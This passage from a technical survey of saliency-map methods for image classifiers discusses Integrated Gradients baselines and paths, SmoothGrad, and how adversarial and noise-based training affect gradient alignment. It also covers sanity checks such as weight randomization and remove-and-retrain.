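The result is exactly perpendicular to the tangent direction, so the fraction in tangent space falls from 1 for the raw gradient to 0. The explanation is still correct. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second each raised the score by 1, and the map correctly shows both contributions. A map of contributions has as many entries as the image, but it isn't a direction in which to change the image.

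### A baseline chosen to align the map

Simpson and colleagues kept the straight line and searched for a different baseline. They estimate the tangent space at the image *x* from an autoencoder, as Bordt and colleagues did, and then use gradient descent to find the baseline *a* that minimises

$$E_x(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi^{\perp}_x\, \text{IG}(x, a)\right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi^{\perp}_x$ keeps only the part of the map perpendicular to the tangent space. Every image gets its own baseline, and every step of the search requires a new Integrated Gradients map.

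On one example each from handwritten digits, faces and clothing, the squared measure of alignment for the optimised maps was 0.94, 0.95 and 0.92, compared with 0.24, 0.06 and 0.16 for a zero baseline. Without squaring, the optimised values are fractions of about 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96, far above anything Bordt and colleagues measured for standard methods. The optimised maps were consistently well aligned across all four datasets, and in the examples they follow the object.

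However, the search can lower its objective just by moving the baseline towards the image. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the whole map shrinks to zero as the baseline approaches the image. Close to the image, halving the difference cuts the objective to a quarter without improving the map's alignment. Simpson and colleagues exclude the image itself as a baseline, but not points arbitrarily close to it. This exclusion also breaks their argument that a best baseline exists, because the argument needs a closed set and removing the image leaves the set open at that point. Minimising the perpendicular part as a share of the whole map would avoid both problems. The high fractions show that the search did more than shrink the maps, since shrinking alone would leave the fraction unchanged.

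A more serious problem is how much freedom the search has. With a linear score $w \cdot x$, the map is $w_i(x_i - a_i)$. To produce any map *m* whatsoever, choose

$$a_i = x_i - \frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

provided no weight is zero. For the image (0.5, 0.5) and weights (2, −0.5), the baseline (0.45, 0.7) gives the map (0.1, 0.1). Another baseline would give a map in the shape of a teapot, and its shares would still add up to the difference in score.

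Deep networks may behave almost the same way as linear models. Simpson and colleagues used a network with ReLUs, whose gradient is constant between jumps. If they explained the class score itself, each step of the search would treat the average gradient as fixed and adjust only the factor $x_i - a_i$, exactly as in the linear case. Their theory requires the baseline to lie on the manifold, which would limit these adjustments, but they describe no step that keeps it there.

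The search optimises for alignment, so high alignment isn't evidence that the map is good. Running the same search on an untrained classifier would be a useful control. If those maps were just as aligned and pretty, little of either quality would come from what the trained classifier had learned. Simpson and colleagues also didn't test whether the maps are faithful or ask people to judge them. A map can't be interpreted without its baseline, since it divides up the difference between the image and that baseline. An optimised baseline might contain half the object, which Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to avoid by asking for a baseline without signal.

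### A guided path through the codes

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, combined a VAE with Guided Integrated Gradients, which avoids steep gradients by first changing the pixels with the smallest derivatives. Their method applies the same rule to the numbers in the code:

1. Encode the baseline and the image, and start at the baseline's code.
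2. Decode the current code into a picture and backpropagate the class probability through the classifier and the decoder, which gives a derivative for each number in the code.
3. Move the 5% of numbers with the smallest derivatives towards their values in the image's code.
4. Repeat, for 200 steps in all.
5. Put the real baseline and the real image at the two ends of the path, and add up the pixel gradients multiplied by the pixel changes.

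Each number in the code affects many pixels, so each step changes them together, for example by shifting the texture, whereas Guided Integrated Gradients would change scattered pixels. Kim and colleagues took their VAE from existing image generators, so the method doesn't require training a new one.

Like Muzellec and colleagues, they scored maps by how fast adding the top pixels raises the predicted probability (insertion) and removing them lowers it (deletion). The comparison included a straight line between codes, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the VAE from that of the guidance (higher is better):

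| Images and network | Straight line, pixels | Guided, pixels | Straight line, codes | Guided, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.363 | 0.360 | 0.464 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.556 | 0.495 | 0.591 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.331 | 0.431 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.170 | 0.239 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.254 | 0.308 | 0.346 |
| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.313 |
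| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.136 | 0.254 | 0.133 | 0.271 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.247 | 0.284 | 0.244 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV1 | 0.202 | 0.277 | 0.194 | 0.328 |

The first column is plain Integrated Gradients and the last is the new method, which beat both plain and Guided Integrated Gradients in every row. Using a straight path through VAE codes instead of pixels slightly lowered the score in every row. If unrealistic images along the path were the main problem with plain Integrated Gradients, this change alone should have helped. The VAE seems to help only when the path also avoids steep gradients. On a larger sample of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, guidance in pixels raised the score from 0.154 to 0.253, and moving the guidance to codes added only 0.014.

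Manifold Integrated Gradients scored below plain Integrated Gradients in eight of the nine settings. This is a weak test, because Kim and colleagues ran only 2 rounds of the search for a shortest path, while Zaher and colleagues allowed up to 300. Even with 2 rounds, it took 47 seconds per image, compared with 5 for the new method, 2 for Guided Integrated Gradients and 1 for plain Integrated Gradients. *FRInGe* used at most 3 rounds, so neither follow-up shows how well a fully optimised path would do on ordinary classifiers.

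The evidence that the guided path stays near real images is mixed. In ResNet18's feature space, 57% of the pictures on the path were close to real photographs, compared with 40% for Guided Integrated Gradients. But ResNet18 gave the correct class an average probability of about 5% along the path (and 3% for Guided Integrated Gradients), so it can't have detected much of the object in most of these pictures. Kim and colleagues concede that some look artificial. They don't report these comparisons for plain Integrated Gradients.

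The score also depends on the VAE. For pets and ResNet18, it was 0.464 with a VAE trained on ImageNet and 0.385 with the one from the image generator Kandinsky, hardly better than the 0.379 of plain Integrated Gradients. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good score. On ImageNet with ResNet18, the Kandinsky VAE had the smallest reconstruction error of the four tested and the lowest score.

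### How a decoder can write on the map

Each pixel's share depends on how its value changes along the path, so a generative model that supplies the path can add its own structure to the map. Suppose the score is $x_1 x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (0, 1). The score is zero at both ends, and a straight path gives neither pixel any share. A decoder's path might instead raise the first pixel to 1, then raise the second to 1, and finally lower the first back to 0. The second pixel rises while the first is 1, so its share is +1. The first pixel falls while the second is 1, so its share is −1. The classifier is the same for both paths, so these shares come from the decoder's detour.

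The same mechanism can give credit to a black pixel that matters, which a straight path from a black baseline never does. But the amount of credit depends on whatever images the decoder produces along the path.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, work out the limits of this effect. If the endpoints are fixed, changing the path can only redistribute attribution among pixels, because the total stays the same. If each pixel affects the score independently of the others, the path doesn't affect the map. A decoder can therefore influence the map only through interactions between pixels, which are common in deep networks.

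Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that their maps come from the classifier and not the decoder. When they randomised the classifier's weights, their maps changed more than those of the other methods, scoring 0.625 against 0.308 for Guided Integrated Gradients and 0.073 for plain Integrated Gradients. But randomising the classifier also changes the route of a guided path, which may account for part of the difference.

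### Is the straight line really the problem?

Kavak and Wachinger tested generative paths against much simpler controls. They used two generators that turn noise into pictures, ran each backwards from the photograph to find a matching noise image, and used that image as the baseline. Unlike plain Integrated Gradients, this method uses a curved path and a baseline that isn't black. To separate the effects of these two changes, they straightened the path while keeping its endpoints, and in another test replaced the matching noise image with an unrelated random one.

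They covered ImageNet, pets and flowers with two networks and nine measures, for 48 comparisons per test. Straightening the path of a diffusion model significantly improved the result in 33 comparisons and worsened it in 3. For the other generator, whose paths are straighter to begin with, it improved 10 and worsened 13. A straight line from one random noise image did better than the diffusion path in 40 comparisons and worse in none, and better than the other generator's path in 23 and worse in 5. These are some of the averages:

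| Path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top pixel on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from black | 0.264 | 0.277 | 71% |
| Diffusion path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 75% |
| Path from the other generator | 0.136 | 0.335 | 79% |
| Straight line from one noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 | 81% |
| Straight lines from 16 noise images, averaged | 0.090 | 0.458 | 85% |

These results suggest that black baselines cause more of the problems in plain Integrated Gradients than straight paths do. Paths through photographs covered in static gave better maps on these measures than paths through darkened photographs, although the images are no more realistic. The deletion and insertion tests may exaggerate the difference because they replace pixels with the average colour of the training images. This colour is closer to noise centred on mid-grey than to black, and Sturmfels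 and colleagues found that a baseline can score better when the test resembles it. The measure in the last column doesn't have this problem and shows the same order.

Averaging over 16 noise images also takes 16 times the computation. With the same amount of computation, averaging over 16 winding paths from a single noise image scored 0.099 on deletion and 0.417 on insertion, so much of the last row's advantage comes from averaging itself.

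Kavak and Wachinger did not test Manifold Integrated Gradients or the guided version with a VAE, so their verdict may not apply to those methods. They also judged qualities other than alignment and didn't measure the fraction in tangent space. In Simpson and colleagues' study, uniform noise was among the worst-aligned baselines. If that also holds for averages over many noise images, the maps that do best on Kavak and Wachinger's tests are not the ones closest to real images.

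### Keeping SmoothGrad's noisy copies near the manifold

SmoothGrad has the same weakness as the straight-line path, since its noisy copies lie far from any real photograph. Most recent work that could bring them closer has other aims. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) train models with noise that follows the data's geometry, to help them generalise. They project ordinary Gaussian noise onto the tangent space, follow a shortest path in that direction to stay on the data's curved surface, or take a random walk along that surface.

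Peng and colleagues average gradients for model inversion, where the goal is to reconstruct what a classifier has learned about a class, such as a person's face. One version averages over random perturbations, as SmoothGrad does, and the other over transformations that preserve the picture's meaning. They report that both bring the gradient closer to the generator's manifold. Kim et al. (2025), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, use a diffusion model to constrain a gradient estimate to the manifold. Their work is more closely related to saliency maps because they apply the estimate to feature attribution.

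However, more realistic copies don't necessarily produce a better-aligned map. In the earlier example with the score $2x + \frac{4}{w}\sin(wz)$, ordinary noise raised the fraction in tangent space from 0.45 to 0.97 by averaging out the ripple along *z*, the direction off the manifold. Noise that stays on the manifold never changes *z*, so every copy has the same gradient, (2, 4), and the fraction stays at 0.45.

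Such noise can still work if the slope off the manifold varies from one real image to the next. Let the score be $2x + \frac{4}{w}\sin(wz)\cos(ux)$. Its gradient on the manifold is $(2,\, 4\cos(ux))$, which equals (2, 4) again at $x = 0$. Averaging over noise along *x* with $u\sigma = 2$ reduces the second entry to $4e^{-2} \approx 0.54$, and the fraction rises to 0.97. Whether a manifold-aware SmoothGrad would improve alignment thus depends on how much the off-manifold part of a classifier's gradient differs between neighbouring real images. Researchers could measure this difference with the autoencoders they already use.

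## Training the model differently instead of changing the map

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients take the classifier as given and change only the calculation of the map. On MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues got a much larger improvement by keeping the raw gradient and changing the classifier:

| Map | Classifier | Average fraction in tangent space |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Standard | 0.31 |
| Input × Gradient | Standard | 0.40 |
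| Raw gradient | Adversarially trained | 0.68 |

Adversarial training raises the share of the raw gradient that lies in the tangent space, measured by squared length, from roughly 10% to 46%. The raw gradient isn't multiplied by the image, so this gain can't come from a digit's blank background, as a gain for Input × Gradient might. Bordt and colleagues report that adversarial training improved alignment on every task they tried.

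The training attacks in this experiment were strong. They could change each digit image by a distance of 1, 4 or 8, chosen at random, while a digit with 150 white pixels is only about 12 units from a blank image. Training with weaker attacks may give a smaller improvement.

Adversarial training, one of several ways to make a model robust, trains it on images altered to raise the loss. Gradient-norm regularization uses unaltered images but penalizes the size of the gradient with respect to the image. Randomized smoothing averages a network's output over noisy copies of an image, and usually trains it on noisy images too.

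### Alignment as insensitivity to off-manifold noise

Srinivas and colleagues explain the effect of robust training with an equivalence: a gradient lies in the tangent space exactly when weak off-manifold noise leaves the score unchanged. The proof needs only the first-order Taylor expansion. Add Gaussian noise *u* with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image. The score changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, and since the noise on different pixels is independent, the expected square of this change is

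$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla f\cdot u)^2\right] = \sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$$

Now keep only $u_N$, the part of the noise perpendicular to the tangent space. Only the perpendicular part of the gradient, $g_N$, responds to it, so the expected square is $\sigma^2\lVert g_N\rVert^2$. Dividing one by the other gives, as $\sigma$ goes to zero,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_N)-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \;\to\; \frac{\lVert g_N\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

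The share of the score's response to noise that comes from the off-manifold part of the gradient equals 1 minus the squared fraction of the gradient in tangent space. On MNIST32, adversarial training lowers this share from roughly 90% to 54%.

This equivalence is close to a restatement, because a gradient lists a network's sensitivities to small changes in its input. But it turns a question about maps into one about what kind of training makes a network ignore off-manifold noise. With stronger noise, the equivalence also depends on how curved the manifold is, since a noisy copy of an image could land near another part of it.

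### Why off-manifold sensitivity goes first

None of the usual robust training methods knows where the manifold is. They penalise sensitivity in every direction equally, so it is surprising that they should improve alignment at all. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the penalty is only half of the training objective. With $g_T$ for the part of the gradient in the tangent space, the objective for gradient-norm regularization splits into

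$$\ell + \lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = \left(\ell + \lambda\lVert g_T\rVert^2\right) + \lambda\lVert g_N\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Reducing $g_T$ eventually raises the loss, because a classifier that separates 3s from 8s has to change its output somewhere between them. Reducing $g_N$ costs nothing, since the training images never vary in those directions.

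In the earlier two-coordinate score $f = 2x + 4z$, *z* is 0 for every real image, so the term $4z$ never affects the output on real data. But it makes the gradient (2, 4). Dropping the term cuts the squared length of the gradient from 20 to 4. Any further cut would have to reduce the slope along *x*, which the classifier needs. Training can therefore fix a kind of misalignment that SmoothGrad does not.

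In a linear classifier, a penalty of $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ removes the random starting values that ordinary training leaves in the weights. Each step of size $\eta$ multiplies this leftover part by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, less than 0.01% of it remains after 5,000 steps.

Srinivas and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis for deep networks and rely on experiments, because they don't have a proof. A deep network uses the same weights for realistic and unrealistic changes to an image, so it may not be able to reduce its sensitivity to one without affecting the other.

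### Too little robustness and too much

Their CIFAR-10 experiment, which compared the effects of steps within the tangent space and perpendicular to it, covered classifiers with increasing amounts of gradient-norm regularization, noise or adversarial training. Separately, they used LPIPS to compare the gradient with the score of the data distribution. All these training methods led through the same three regimes:

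| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to the score of the data distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on the manifold | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

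The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given the true distribution of images. The experiment had to use a diffusion model's estimate of the score instead.

On full-size ImageNet photographs, the similarity rose with the robustness of the pretrained models tested. The tests on photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels also included models trained to be excessively robust, and both accuracy and similarity fell for those models.

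The equivalence theorem alone doesn't predict this fall, because the fraction in tangent space would stay the same if training shrank both parts of the gradient by the same factor. A more likely reason is that an excessively robust classifier stops responding to the realistic changes that distinguish the classes. The published curves show only the two sensitivities and the LPIPS similarity, so we can't tell from them whether the fraction in tangent space also peaks and falls.

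A model that is less sensitive off the manifold than on it can still have a gradient that lies mostly outside the tangent space, because equal sensitivity only puts the gradient at the chance level. With 128 tangent directions and 2,944 perpendicular ones, a tangent step would have to change the output about $\sqrt{2944/128} \approx 4.8$ times as much as a perpendicular one for half of the gradient's squared length to lie in the tangent space. Zaher and colleagues, who build on adversarially trained ImageNet models, cite the theory as showing that greater robustness off the manifold than on it forces gradients to lie approximately in the tangent space, but this is true only when the difference in robustness is large.

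Robust training also seems to reduce sensitivity to irrelevant parts of the image. In the dataset that places a letter "A" above or below each digit, a standard ResNet18 was less affected by noise on the letter than by noise on the digit. The difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet18.

### Gradient penalties and sparse maps

When Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017, they suggested penalising large derivatives during training. That year, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* reported that people found adversarial changes to images easier to interpret when they came from models trained with such a penalty. The paper speculated that adversarial training would not have this benefit, but called for a larger study to check. Later work on the gradients of adversarially trained models suggests that it does.

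The penalty also works on ImageNet. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba trained a vision transformer in three ways and attacked it by changing each pixel value by up to 4/255:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Gradient-norm regularization | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.1% |

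The penalty required about 60% as much computation as adversarial training. Both robust models had gradients that concentrated on the edges in the photographs. Conversely, training a model to concentrate its gradients on edges made it more robust, even without a penalty on the size of the gradients.

The penalty worked better with smooth activation functions, which the transformer has. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs lost accuracy quickly under the same penalty and gained little robustness, while a version with smooth activations did almost as well as it did with adversarial training. A likely reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly close to the training image, so the gradient can be small at the image but large nearby.

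The map also depends on which attack the model is trained against. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. To first order, an attack of length at most $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$, while an attack that changes every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$ can raise it by $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but the absolute values of their entries add up to 7 and 5. Training against the second attack therefore favours gradients with a few large entries and many zeros.

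Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They showed that, as the numbers of images and hidden units grow and the attack shrinks, training selects from the classifiers with the lowest possible loss one that minimises the average sum of absolute derivatives plus a measure of complexity. The proof concerns an objective closely related to adversarial training and assumes that images can occur everywhere in a region of pixel space.

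That assumption excludes a thin manifold, so the theorem explains sparse maps but not aligned ones. Sparsity and alignment can even conflict. If the only realistic change brightens two pixels equally, a gradient of (1, 1) lies entirely in the tangent space, but the sparser gradient (1, 0) keeps only 0.71 of its length when projected onto that space.

### Noise during training, at test time or both

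SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a smoothed score, so the equivalence applies to it too. Its map lies in the tangent space exactly when weak off-manifold noise doesn't change the smoothed score. But an ordinary network isn't trained to classify noisy images, so nothing in its training encourages the smoothed score to have this property.

Training on noisy images does encourage this. Suppose the network learns to make *f* match a target *y*, with squared error as the loss. If *f* is linear over the range of the noise, the average loss is

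$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+\epsilon)-y)^2\right] = (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$$

Training with weak noise works much like adding a gradient-norm penalty to the loss, and it can remove the constant off-manifold slopes that SmoothGrad leaves in place.

Smilkov and colleagues compared saliency maps for a digit classifier and for Inception with noise added during training, at test time (SmoothGrad), at both stages and at neither. Noise during training also made the maps cleaner, and adding noise at both stages gave the most coherent maps. This fits the idea that the two kinds of noise remove partly different things from the maps. However, they compared example maps by eye and did not measure alignment.

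Kaur and colleagues didn't average a standard network's gradients in their image-generation experiment, so they can't separate the effect of training from that of averaging.

One of their checks suggests that training matters more than averaging. They varied the number of noisy copies per step from 1 to 75 and saw little difference above 20. A single copy gave images only slightly less developed; for example, one terrier had fewer ears. Using one copy removes the averaging within a step, but the process ran for 300 steps, and if each used new noise, some averaging still took place across steps.

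The noise level had a clearer effect on the images. At $\sigma = 1$, the process tended to produce one coherent object, while at 0.25 it scattered features of the object across the image. More noise also makes the smoothed classifier less accurate, so getting the clearest images can mean getting fewer correct predictions.

### Adversarial training with blurred feature maps

Adversarial training can make maps so sparse that they lose parts of the object. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi tried to fix this by adding a smoothing step after the network's first block of layers. The step blurs each feature map (the grid of activations for one feature), combines the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the original maps. Unlike SmoothGrad, it averages neighbouring positions within one image and is a permanent part of the network.

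They compared standard training, adversarial training and adversarial training with the blur on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The robust models were much less accurate on ordinary images:

| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
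| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 4.8% to 54.3%. On attacked ImageNette images, accuracy rose only from 1.6% to 12.2%, a small gain given that accuracy on unaltered images fell by 25 points.

Bhusal and colleagues then measured two properties of the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients maps. Sparseness runs from 0 to 1. Output-side instability is the largest relative change in the map among nearby images with the same predicted class, divided by the change in the class scores. Each cell gives the values for standard training, adversarial training and adversarial training with the blur, in that order:

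| Dataset | Map | Sparseness | Output-side instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Raw gradient | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.77, 0.83, 0.82 | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Raw gradient | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.61, 0.71, 0.71 | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Raw gradient | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |
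| ImageNette | Integrated Gradients | 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 |

Adversarial training made every map sparser and every instability score worse. The blur kept most of the sparseness and recovered only some of the lost stability. On CIFAR-10 the recovery is tiny for the raw gradient and uncertain for Integrated Gradients, because two tables in the paper give different values for the same model, 4.36 and 4.16. Mean and median filters gave broadly similar results, so the benefit doesn't depend on a Gaussian blur.

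The loss of output-side stability may partly come from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in class scores. Robust training makes class scores change less between nearby images. If the maps of a standard and a robust model both change by 10%, but the class scores change by 0.5 in the standard model and 0.1 in the robust one, the robust model's measured instability is five times as high. The measure also divides each pixel's change by its original value, which penalises sparse maps because many of their values are close to zero.

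A simpler test gave the opposite result. Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images without changing the predicted class and compared the maps before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more stable, and the blur made them even more stable, especially on ImageNette.

They also removed the top-ranked pixels and measured how much the models' performance dropped. On CIFAR-10, the raw gradient's score rose from 0.20 with standard training to 0.23 with adversarial training and 0.24 with the blur. The score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.42 to 0.49 with adversarial training and stayed at 0.49 with the blur. Changing the training helped both maps, but the raw gradient of the robust model still scored far below Integrated Gradients on the standard model. These comparisons between models call for some caution, because a model can also score higher by being easier to disrupt.

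For the user study, 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision rated raw gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They didn't know which model had produced each map. They rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with statements that the map gave enough information to understand the decision and that they trusted the classification because of it. They also chose the most comprehensible of the three maps side by side:

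| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants described the standard model's maps as too noisy and the adversarially trained model's maps as sharper but incomplete. This is more direct evidence than LPIPS scores that training changes what people see in a raw gradient. But even the best maps scored only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and the blur raised trust by just 0.06 points. The study included no SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients maps, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer a robust model's raw gradient to a smoothed map of a standard model.

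Participants also gave the lowest trust ratings to the standard model, even though it was about ten percentage points more accurate than the others on both datasets.

### A map of a different model

A post-hoc method describes the model someone already has. If a hospital uses a standard classifier, a SmoothGrad map may describe it imperfectly, but the map comes from that classifier's weights. If the hospital trains a robust replacement, the new model's gradient explains the replacement, which may rely on different features. Robust training discourages a network from using fine detail that a small change could disrupt, even if that detail helps to predict the label.

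On CIFAR-10, the standard classifier got 90.9% of test images right and the adversarially trained one got 80.5%, so they disagreed on at least 10.4% of the images. For those images, even a perfect map of the robust model would explain a different prediction from the one the standard model made. Robust training is therefore an option for someone still choosing a model, if the clearer gradients and resistance to attack are worth the extra mistakes.

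## Whether clearer maps tell the truth about the model

A random direction from the tangent space looks structured and is perfectly aligned, but it contains no information about the classifier. A method that returned such directions as saliency maps would produce the same maps for a trained digit classifier, a network that has memorised random labels and an untrained network.

Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment as only a necessary condition. A map must also depend on the model, which requires a separate test. Their user study can't test this because the students judged only how the maps looked.

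### Randomizing the classifier's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, introduced the best-known test of this kind. The researchers computed a map for a trained network, replaced the learned weights with random ones and computed the map again. If the two maps are alike, the method can't be showing what the network learned. They randomized one block of layers after another, from the output back towards the image, which took 17 steps for Inception v3.

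"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps from before and after the model's weights were randomized, partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The raw gradient map changed substantially, while the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed, even after every weight was randomized.

For Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the values. In one example, the outline of a photographed bird remained visible after the weights of several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

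SmoothGrad's map also changed a lot. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts this as a pass but points out that the map became a noisy drawing of edges instead of pure noise.

A very small network shows how edges can appear without any learning. It slides one 3 by 3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$ over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for the pixel at position *i*, *j* is

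$$\sum_{k,l} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where *a* is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In an even patch of sky, neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so all the pixels get the same derivative. Along an edge only some are on, so the derivative differs from its surroundings. This happens with random weights too. If deep networks behave similarly, SmoothGrad may make such edges easier to see by removing the grain around them.

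In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially. Many values in the Integrated Gradients maps changed sign, but the digit was still easy to see, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

To find out how much of this came from the image, the researchers multiplied the same photograph by two different random vectors and compared the products. The photograph dominated both products, so methods that approximate Input × Gradient could mostly be returning the input when the gradients are noisy.

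### Signs, black pixels and noise

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) presented an earlier version of this work at a workshop, as *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, disputed it in *A Note about*. They traced the method's apparent insensitivity on handwritten digits to two choices in the analysis.

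The first was to include black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. With a black baseline their share is always zero, whatever the network. If a fraction *p* of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute values is about

$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

For $p = 0.8$ this is 0.98, so maps from two unrelated networks would look almost identical by this measure. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. Multiplying the digits by random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424, so the image itself could account for the remaining correlation.

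The second choice was to discard the signs. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly don't claim that this result makes Integrated Gradients trustworthy, and they accept that people look at pictures rather than numbers. Discarding the signs is a serious problem for photographs, where Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave the clearest maps. Taking absolute values removes the part of an Integrated Gradients map that depends most visibly on the model.

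The results of sanity checks also depend on the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing a check on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence against a saliency method. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, but a map of a random network may highlight it too. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. They did not test SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

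Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a bias that affects the comparison between noisy and clean maps more directly. The original test also used structural similarity, which compares small patches of two maps. Binder and colleagues proved that this measure tends to be lowest when the patches are uncorrelated, so a method that returned new random noise every time would score very well. The raw gradient benefits more than smoother maps do because its grain behaves much like noise.

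They also point out that a network with random top layers still partly resembles the original. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals around the randomized weights, and the class scores before and after randomization were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same. In other networks, strong activations in the lower layers tend to dominate regardless of the random weights that come after them. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more.

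When Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked patches of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation predicted the drop in the classifier's output much better than the raw gradient, Input × Gradient or Integrated Gradients. The randomization test gave the reverse ranking. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

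Hedström et al. (2023) proposed two variants of the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* and reported that both were more reliable. One averages each method's maps over slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them. For the raw gradient, this is essentially SmoothGrad, so the variant doesn't test the raw gradient map that people would see. The other measures how much more disordered a map becomes when all the weights are random (*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2024). A map that is already close to noise can't become much more disordered, so this variant probably favours clean maps.

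*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the original procedure, in this case to a vision transformer designed to be interpretable. It finds low similarity after randomization and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Binder and colleagues' results don't support such a strong conclusion, because low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights.

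### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct approach is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the classifier gets worse. The trouble is that a classifier may also fail because it has never seen pictures with holes in them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore retrained the classifier on images with the same kind of holes. Their test, called remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

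1. Compute a map for every training and test image, and rank the pixels.
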